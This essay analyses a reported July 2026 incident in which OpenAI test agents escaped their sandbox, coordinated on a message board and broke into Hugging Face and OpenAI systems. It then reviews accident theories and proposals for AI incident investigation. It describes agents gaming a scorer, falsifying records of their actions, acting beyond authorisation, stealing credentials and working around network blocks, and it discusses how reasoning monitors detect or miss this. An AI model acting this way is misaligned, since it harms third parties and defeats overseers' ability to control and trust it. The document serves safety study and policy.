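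Just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the first run METR studied began, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins left exposed online and shared them. On 11 July, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to extract secrets from its servers, and later to run their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

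Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, agents set off an alarm at OpenAI by attacking the company's own research systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It had discovered that attack only because of the later one on its own systems.

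### What the agents were trying to do

The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public in a version with more safeguards.

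Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so much of their later work went into deceiving a check that did not exist.

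METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for answers, though its accompanying article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes the mistake about the scorer.

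In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another stopped because it had no permission, then resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few refused, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents METR followed on the board in this period took part.

### Active failures, latent conditions and absent defences

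Reason's categories, with defences that OpenAI had switched off or not extended to the test listed separately, give the following.

| Type | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Active failure | On 27 June, staff found the message board and let the test continue | Agents kept their administrator access until 5 July |
| Active failure | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | Agents were back on the internet within hours |
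| Latent condition | Many agents shared one package service with internet access | The same service let agents reach each other and the outside world |
| Latent condition | Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating | Agents probably became readier to probe their surroundings |
| Latent condition | Some tasks apparently had no solution | Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to score |
| Latent condition | Rules on reporting concerns and stopping tests were unclear | A warning from May did not reach the people who needed it |
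| Latent condition | Hugging Face's software had unknown flaws, and users had exposed their logins | The agents had a way in |
| Absent defence | Safety filters and the cautious instructions used in products were off | Less stood in the way of an agent that went out of bounds |
| Absent defence | No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the test | OpenAI learned of the break-in only after it was over |

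The table omits the agents' own actions. The defences existed to contain the agents, so it seems more useful to treat the agents as the hazard than to call their actions active failures, although that label could also apply because the agents were operating the computers.

Restarting the tests looks reckless mainly in hindsight, because responders had first repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and their leaders did not know that agents had been coordinating for weeks. The other active failure is easier to criticise, because the staff on call on 27 June had seen the message board themselves.

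The evidence for the unsolvable tasks is unusually good. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Compared with the other 700 tasks, each unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This does not prove that impossibility led agents to join the board, because agents also worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to join. The 198 may also not be the only impossible tasks. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents may have used a different weakness in some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved, since its scorer did not check which one they used.

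OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often.

The missed warning in May is more serious because the research model went through training while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI believes that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. A delay in repairing a cracked wing gives the crack time to grow, but the delay at OpenAI may also have taught a new model to look for weaknesses.

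OpenAI turned off the safety filters to measure what the model could do without them, but a monitor that only read the agents' reasoning would not have spoiled the measurement. The software developer Simon Willison suggests a more ordinary explanation for the lax monitoring, which is that a company running thousands of tasks in parallel can easily miss a few agents leaving each other messages.

### Would monitoring have prevented it?

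OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Whether this would have prevented the break-in is a counterfactual with two parts:

P(break-in prevented) = P(alarm in time) × P(staff stop the test, given the alarm)

OpenAI's claim concerns the first part, and it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so detecting the same case again is an easy test. The claim is also about OpenAI's current monitor, which may be better than the one it could have switched on in July. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised across tens of thousands of agents. Too many would have made it less effective, as with the conflict alerts in the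 Washington tower. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, and neither account mentions a published study from outside the company that confirms the claim.

The second part, that staff would have stopped the test, is more doubtful. When an alarm sounded on 27 June, staff traced it to agents using a message board and let the test continue. If the new monitor had a 95 percent chance of raising the alarm, and staff had a 50 percent chance of responding by stopping the test, the chance of preventing the break-in would have been about 48 percent. If staff had a 90 percent chance of stopping the test, it would have been about 86 percent.

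OpenAI has since changed the rule as well as the monitor. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to Kroll and colleagues' advice on launches. Staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July, so a day's warning would have left plenty of time. The monitor and the new rule together would therefore probably have prevented this break-in, though the monitor alone might not have.

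A similar problem affects OpenAI's claim that its safety filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks, so flagging this work does not show that a filter can distinguish an agent doing its assignment from one attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands, is more promising. Preliminary trials on records of the incident indicate that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

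### The same facts through three models

Someone using the Swiss cheese model would look for the holes and ask why they lined up. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but the package service let them past both barriers. This was a common-cause failure, like the loss of the DC-10's hydraulics. The one defence that stopped the attack while it was under way belonged to Hugging Face, a separate company with its own staff and alarms. The obvious recommendations are to add layers that do not depend on the same service and to repair the flaws the agents used. OpenAI's plan does this, with two separate layers of network isolation for risky tests.

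In the July attack, one agent got past a barrier and posted what it had found, and others started from there. OpenAI's claim that a group of agents facing several independent controls "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite" does not describe this attack. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet, but the run continued and the agent found another way out. Layers protect least when agents keep their progress and lose nothing by failing, as these did. One recommendation that follows, though it isn't obvious from the Swiss cheese model, is to treat a blocked escape as a reason to stop the agent.

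Perrow's theory points to the number of agents and the connections between them. Nobody could have listed every way that tens of thousands of agents might combine what they found in a shared service. The agents were also tightly coupled. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in attacking Hugging Face. After one of them posted a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, participation rose above 90 percent within hours. Following Perrow would mean giving each test its own copy of the package service, running fewer agents at once, and adding a delay before one agent can read what another has written. OpenAI's plan isolates supporting services more strictly but does not mention running fewer agents.

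Perrow would also have been wary of the tools OpenAI is building to halt tests across the company, because agents might take them over. On 19 July, less than three hours after OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials belonging to that tool.

Even so, "normal accident" describes the whole incident poorly. The exact route into Hugging Face was unforeseeable, but agents had already escaped through the package service in May. Turner's incubation theory fits better, because staff received several warnings over six weeks and no one connected them.

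In Leveson's STAMP, the main question is why the people in control did not know what was happening or could not act on it. On 5 July, the responders thought the problem was a compromised package service and did not know that a group of agents would try again. On 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its own data, OpenAI did not know that Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's test. The team that had seen the messages in May could have corrected the first misunderstanding, and perhaps the second.

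STPA's four questions work well on the decision to stop a test. On 27 June staff did not stop it when they should have, and on 5 July they stopped it for too short a time. The analysis would also have to cover what to do with a task that had no solution, a decision OpenAI had left to the agents. The agents had no good way to report such a task, and giving up earned no reward. The resulting recommendations are clearer authority to stop tests, reports that reach the people responsible for the tests, and a reward for agents that say a task is broken. OpenAI has adopted versions of all three.

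For this incident, STAMP produces the most useful recommendations about people, and the Swiss cheese model produces the most useful ones about computers. Only Perrow's theory singles out the scale of the test as a danger. All three would have been harder to apply before the incident. An STPA diagram can include a shared service, but the analyst would have had to notice that agents could use a store of software to write to each other.

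### Security failure or misaligned model?

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, argues that the incident was "a systems problem more than an alignment problem". Haldar would like a dry account, closer to an NTSB crash report, and objects to commentators who describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing. Much of the evidence supports the view that this was mainly a systems problem. OpenAI gave many agents one login, left a path to the internet open and did not act on an alarm. A security engineer would have criticised all three even if the intruders had been people.

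The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he says that OpenAI understands it has a problem but is wrong to consider it "mostly prosaic". He also faults the company's procedures. In an earlier post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, he called the lack of supervision "colossal" and listed it alongside misalignment and weak infrastructure. He also writes that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board several times and decided not to halt the work or tell senior staff. OpenAI confirms that a team saw the activity in late May and that staff let a test continue in June, but its report does not explain why the first team's observations were not passed on.

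OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of failure. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and lists four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its technical report is more reassuring, describing "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents combined.

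That description is hard to accept. The test included tasks that no model had solved, which made up 22 percent of the total. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Each of these conditions was common, so it is not surprising that they occurred together. OpenAI might answer that the combination is rare in the products its customers use. It reports that in early experiments, its production software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym.

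This result supports Haldar, because it suggests the setting made an enormous difference. It is less reassuring at the scale of the July tests. Seven attackers instead of 700 would have had far fewer discoveries to share, but a single agent found both the first usable logins and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face. Mowshowitz could add that instructions which suppress a tendency do not remove it, and that somebody else may run a similar model without them.

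Both the security weaknesses and the agents' behaviour pass the strict counterfactual test. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever their inclinations, if the sandboxes had held, and the open path would have done no harm if the agents had stopped when they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. The disagreement is about which repair would prevent the next incident. Better isolation would help against many kinds of agent, and OpenAI could introduce it within weeks. But after the repairs of early July, agents found new weaknesses within hours, so a company that relied on isolation alone would have to find every gap before they did. The evidence supports doing the security work first, but not treating it as a substitute for alignment.

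The incident also bears on the finding by Hägele and colleagues that models' errors become less consistent as they work for longer. The agents were disorganised in many ways. They ignored each other's requests to wait, and spent days on a problem they could have solved by submitting an answer they already had. Yet hundreds of them pursued the same unwanted aim for days. Their effort was pointless because they were mistaken about the scorer, but it still did harm.

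### An accident, and a near miss for what?

The incident was an accident by the definition used for air crashes, because OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to repair its systems. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). It was also an attack from Hugging Face's point of view, because the intruder kept looking for a way through its defences.

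The incident was also a near miss for a larger accident of the same kind. On 13 July, agents altered private Hugging Face code and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached the company's live software, which many other organisations use. At OpenAI, agents put tampered software where other tests could have loaded it, though the company found no sign that any had. The attack also lost most of its coordinators early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. METR does not know why they stopped, but it was not a response to the attack, which OpenAI had not yet discovered.

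The agents' own behaviour limited some of the damage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, and whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks. METR's findings partly answer these questions. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the plan was dropped. Agents did try to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some successful, small-scale fakes. In the cases METR saw, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. One refusal is weak evidence that agents would reliably refuse to manipulate people, and the techniques for falsifying records would work just as well for an agent that did want to deceive people.

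It is much less clear whether the incident was a near miss for an AI catastrophe. For about 11 days OpenAI did not know that its agents were back on the internet, but it could still stop them, and did so once it looked. This was a serious loss of oversight, but it fell short of the loss of control that would make a catastrophe possible. The agents were working towards a passing score, and their access depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A lasting loss of control would have required some way for them to keep running elsewhere. They used outside servers to store files and run commands, but OpenAI's list of key events includes no attempt to copy the model itself.

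## Who would investigate an AI accident, and with what evidence

Outsiders know as much as they do about the Hugging Face break-in largely because OpenAI gave some of them access. After a plane crash, by contrast, a government agency investigates whether or not the airline agrees, using recorders the plane was required to carry. The United States has no equivalent system for AI agents, though several proposals would create parts of one.

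### How air accident investigation works

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) first adopted in 1951, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft may send representatives. France therefore led the Germanwings inquiry, although the airline was German and the flight had left from Spain. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame should be separate. Investigators should publish their report within a year if they can, and an authority that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to say what it will do. ICAO cannot punish a country that ignores these rules.

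In the United States, the NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because it often had to judge the department's own work. When it investigated the collision over the Potomac, for example, it had to judge a helicopter route drawn by the FAA, which is part of that department. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, enter premises, and take wreckage away for testing.

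Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) need help from the companies they investigate. Manufacturers, airlines and unions join an inquiry as "parties" and lend their engineers, but the NTSB decides who takes part and keeps out lawyers and insurers. In 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the evidence but could still subpoena the company's records.

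People suing for damages cannot use the board's report in court, although they can use much of the factual evidence behind it. This restriction makes it somewhat easier for companies to be frank.

The NTSB's main weakness is that it cannot order changes. A year after the Potomac collision, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still asking Congress to act. She told senators that a bill then waiting in the House would have prevented the accident, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). When House members offered their own package, she called its requirements "watered-down" (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). The board's independence is also limited. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

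### Recorders and confidential reports

An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. Their cases can survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, but recordings can still be lost or incomplete for simpler reasons. After the 737 MAX panel blew out, investigators lost the crew's conversation because the voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time. In the Jeju Air crash in South Korea in December 2024, both recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact.

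An older case is closer to the problem with AI agents, because someone on board may have switched off a recorder built to survive a fire. In December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 dived into a river in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. Before the dive, the voice recorder had stopped, followed a few minutes later by the data recorder. American investigators thought that a pilot, probably the captain, had cut the power to the voice recorder and crashed deliberately. The Indonesian investigators decided there was too little evidence to establish a cause.

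Investigators also learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The FAA then tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days and has had a clean record for the past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

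### The conditions of METR and Redwood's inquiry

METR and Redwood's inquiry had some of these features but lacked most of the powers.

| Feature | Air accident investigation | METR and Redwood's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | The country where the crash happened must do it | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Scope | Investigators follow the causes wherever they lead | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
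| Time | A year for the Potomac collision | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Records | Investigators can seize or subpoena them | OpenAI supplied them on request |
| Witnesses | Investigators can compel testimony | Nine OpenAI researchers agreed to talk |
| Tests | Investigators examine the wreckage | Investigators could not run the main model |
| Publication | The agency decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
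| Remedies | The agency makes recommendations | OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope |

OpenAI was more cooperative than it had to be. It first offered the three investigators two days, then invited them back twice when they raised problems with the data. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that read the message board and refused to attack would have been less likely to appear in that set, so the investigators could not use it to tell how common refusal was. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agents had used the board.

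OpenAI limited METR's public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that no redactions other than those it discloses were important to the report's conclusions, so the redactions seem to have done little damage.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Its need for future access is a bigger threat to its independence. METR writes in a footnote that it was aware a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the influence. The NTSB does not have this problem because it can investigate without an invitation.

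The restrictions on scope are harder to make up for. The investigators were not asked to establish how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI itself examined the training. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either. This is a sensible way to store dangerous evidence, as long as somebody independent can eventually test it.

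### Falsified records and an unreliable assistant

A search found clear evidence of faked actions in 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. That figure is a minimum, because the search missed fakes by the agent that had started the main message board. If the search caught two out of three affected transcripts, the true figure would be about 11 percent. The fakes that the investigators found were obvious tests. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledges that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

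The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held the board. The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the messages, but they think it unlikely because the attempts they saw had failed.

There was also far too much for people to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the average was five million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 160 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers.

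These assistants overlooked data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One assistant reported that an agent had used a stolen login to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to check, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

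METR did not catch its assistants lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. Using a model to investigate its own behaviour carries the same risk of common-cause failure as using it to monitor itself. Using a model from another company would reduce that risk. People can also check a random sample of the findings. If 60 randomly chosen findings all proved correct, investigators could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the rest were wrong. But the investigators found it difficult to tell whether a finding was correct, because the transcripts and the assistants' reports were hard to interpret.

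### What a recorder for AI agents would need

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, and his colleagues set out a framework for investigating robot accidents in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). They wanted robots that care for elderly people or play with children to carry an "ethical black box", similar to a flight recorder, that would log what the robot sensed, decided and did. Investigators would combine this log with witnesses' accounts. The robots they had in mind might break or misjudge a situation, but would not try to rewrite the log.

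For agents that might, the recorder has to be outside their reach. The federal practices published in October 2026 recommend tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports. One common method is to link the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

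hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If a company lodged the latest fingerprint with an outsider every hour, any later change to an older entry would show. But this would not detect entries that were false when written. Many of the fakes in July were of this kind, because the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another.

Detecting this kind of falsification requires a second record made by a different system. The website or database that an agent contacts can keep its own log, and an investigator can compare the two records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than as evidence. The advice is sound, although Mitiga has a commercial interest in it.

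The July records also had more ordinary gaps. They included approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Resets of the agents' computers had erased some records of recent activity. A recorder would need an accurate clock and storage that survives resets. It would also need to identify the agent and the company responsible, which Hugging Face could not do from its own logs.

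How long records need to be kept depends on how long companies take to notice a problem. TechRadar reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days. If its logs had lasted only 30 days, the relevant ones would already have been gone, as the records were for the investigators of the 737 MAX panel. Text is cheap to store, so the main reason to delete it that soon is that it may contain customers' private information. Aviation faces a similar conflict over cockpit conversations. American law lets the NTSB listen to the whole recording but forbids it to release the audio, and the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts.

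Investigators of an AI accident can run the model again, whereas aviation investigators cannot replay a dead pilot's decisions. Suppose an agent joined an attack after another agent told it to go ahead. Investigators could restart it 100 times from just before that message, then another 100 times without the message. If it attacked in 80 of the first set and 20 of the second, the message clearly mattered. This test requires an exact copy of the model and its surroundings, and the October practices recommend preserving both as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The result would still be uncertain if the model could tell that it was in a reconstruction.

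Standards for records of AI incidents are at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, plans to study how logging should change for AI incidents, including what counts as forensic evidence.

### Proposals for an investigator

In July 2026, before its inquiry at OpenAI began, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst AI incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. It wants investigators to work out which training, if any, encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access investigators would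 need, including permission to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, researchers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would turn the counterfactual test that accident investigators apply on paper into an experiment, but it may be very expensive for a large model.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI had little of this access. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes that laws fill such gaps. Its seven recommendations closely match problems in the Hugging Face case.

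| Recommendation | Problem in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents were in a test, not in a product |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The inquiry needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
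| Specify which data companies must keep | The transcripts had gaps |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A frank report could help someone sue the company |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | No outside body had to check OpenAI's repairs |

A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a permanent investigator, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the NTSB, and the board could subpoena witnesses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the board would investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That wording might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, a private company, and it would probably not cover the false murder tip, which involved no hacking. A board limited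 to cyberattacks could also miss the next accident if it happened in a hospital or a laboratory, for example.

The United States has tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021. Senator Gary Peters compared it to the NTSB at a U.S. Senate hearing, but unlike the NTSB, it could not issue subpoenas, and some of its part-time members worked for companies in the industry it was reviewing. It still published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board like Markey's would be safer from that kind of interruption because Congress would have to pass a law to abolish it.

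Some companies prefer to share reports among themselves. In August 2026, contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other firms published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would notify anyone affected as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and report on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A company would have to report an incident even if its agent believed its surroundings were simulated.

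The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system as a model and says that SAFE should concentrate on learning rather than blame or enforcement. But it describes NASA's system as a way to respond to flight accidents, which the system's legal protection excludes. Pilots get leniency for near misses, while the NTSB investigates crashes with full powers. SAFE would handle both near misses and accidents through confidential reports. It could help companies learn from each other's near misses, as TWA might have learned from United's, but it would be a poor substitute for an investigator after a serious accident.

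### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. This may be because the law covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The category closest to the break-in is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count. The law will therefore reliably produce reports about disasters, but few about the events that lead to them.

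From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning facts that give them good reason to believe it did. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law that also begins in 2027, with independent audits from 2028.

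New York's shorter deadline helps less than it seems to. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip, so if the tip had counted as a critical incident, New York's rule would have required a report by day 75 and California's by day 87.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI objects that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor regular sharing of lessons with other developers. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to help. But it can choose whether to use these powers, whereas a country where an airliner crashes must investigate.

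The US government became more active in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip and 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted on a real State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that reporting incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

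A week later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. By this definition, the forbidden internet access in May would probably have been reportable two months before the break-in. The practices also invite reports of near misses.

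The definition excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed, such as a hacker who plants hidden instructions, but it leaves unclear whether another AI agent can be such a source. In July, many agents attacked Hugging Face because other agents had asked them to. If those requests count as instructions from an adversary, a company could argue that the definition excludes what each recruited agent did. It makes more sense to treat the whole group as the source of the incident, and the definition allows this because it refers to "one or more" agents.

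As of 12 November, officials were still working on national standards for reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, they met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may well prevent some accidents, but they work for the company, and after an accident somebody would have to examine what they had missed.

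Several bills in Congress would require reports and audits, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and be regularly reviewed by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. If the federal reporting threshold were as high as California's, the government could learn less under a single national rule than it would from the states.

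### Objections to a powerful investigator

Companies worry that investigators would expose trade secrets. The NTSB routinely handles manufacturers' confidential designs, and the law restricts what it may publish about them. Trade secrets are therefore a reason to limit what investigators publish, not what they can see. A secret is harder to protect when it is also the cause of the accident. If a particular way of training a model made it dangerous, other developers would need to know enough about the method to avoid it.

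Security is a different problem. An investigator may have to run a model that has already attacked someone, and every extra copy has to be guarded. Investigators could work on the developer's isolated computers, as NTSB staff sometimes supervise tests in a manufacturer's laboratory, but they would then be relying on equipment that might itself have failed.

Several bodies may also want to investigate the same event. For airplane crashes, Annex 13 gives the lead to the country where the crash happened. An AI accident may not have a single location. OpenAI's agents were running on the company's servers, used other companies' computers, and attacked a firm with offices in New York and Paris. Governments could agree that the developer's country leads and the victims' countries send representatives. Some duplication is useful, though. After Ethiopia published its final report on the 737 MAX crash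 there, the NTSB issued comments saying that the report had not dealt adequately with the crew's performance, and readers could compare the two.

Expertise is probably the tightest constraint. The executive writing in TechRadar counts more than 80 incidents that four AI companies disclosed or that others documented between July and October 2026. At that rate there would be about 240 a year. A board with 50 investigators, working in teams of five for three months at a time, could investigate 40 a year. It would have to choose the most serious or instructive cases and leave the rest to the companies. It would also have to recruit from those companies, or borrow their engineers as the NTSB does.

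The conflict between candour and liability has no simple solution. A useful report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. NASA's system works partly because NASA cannot punish pilots. By contrast, one of the Super Intelligence Force's co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

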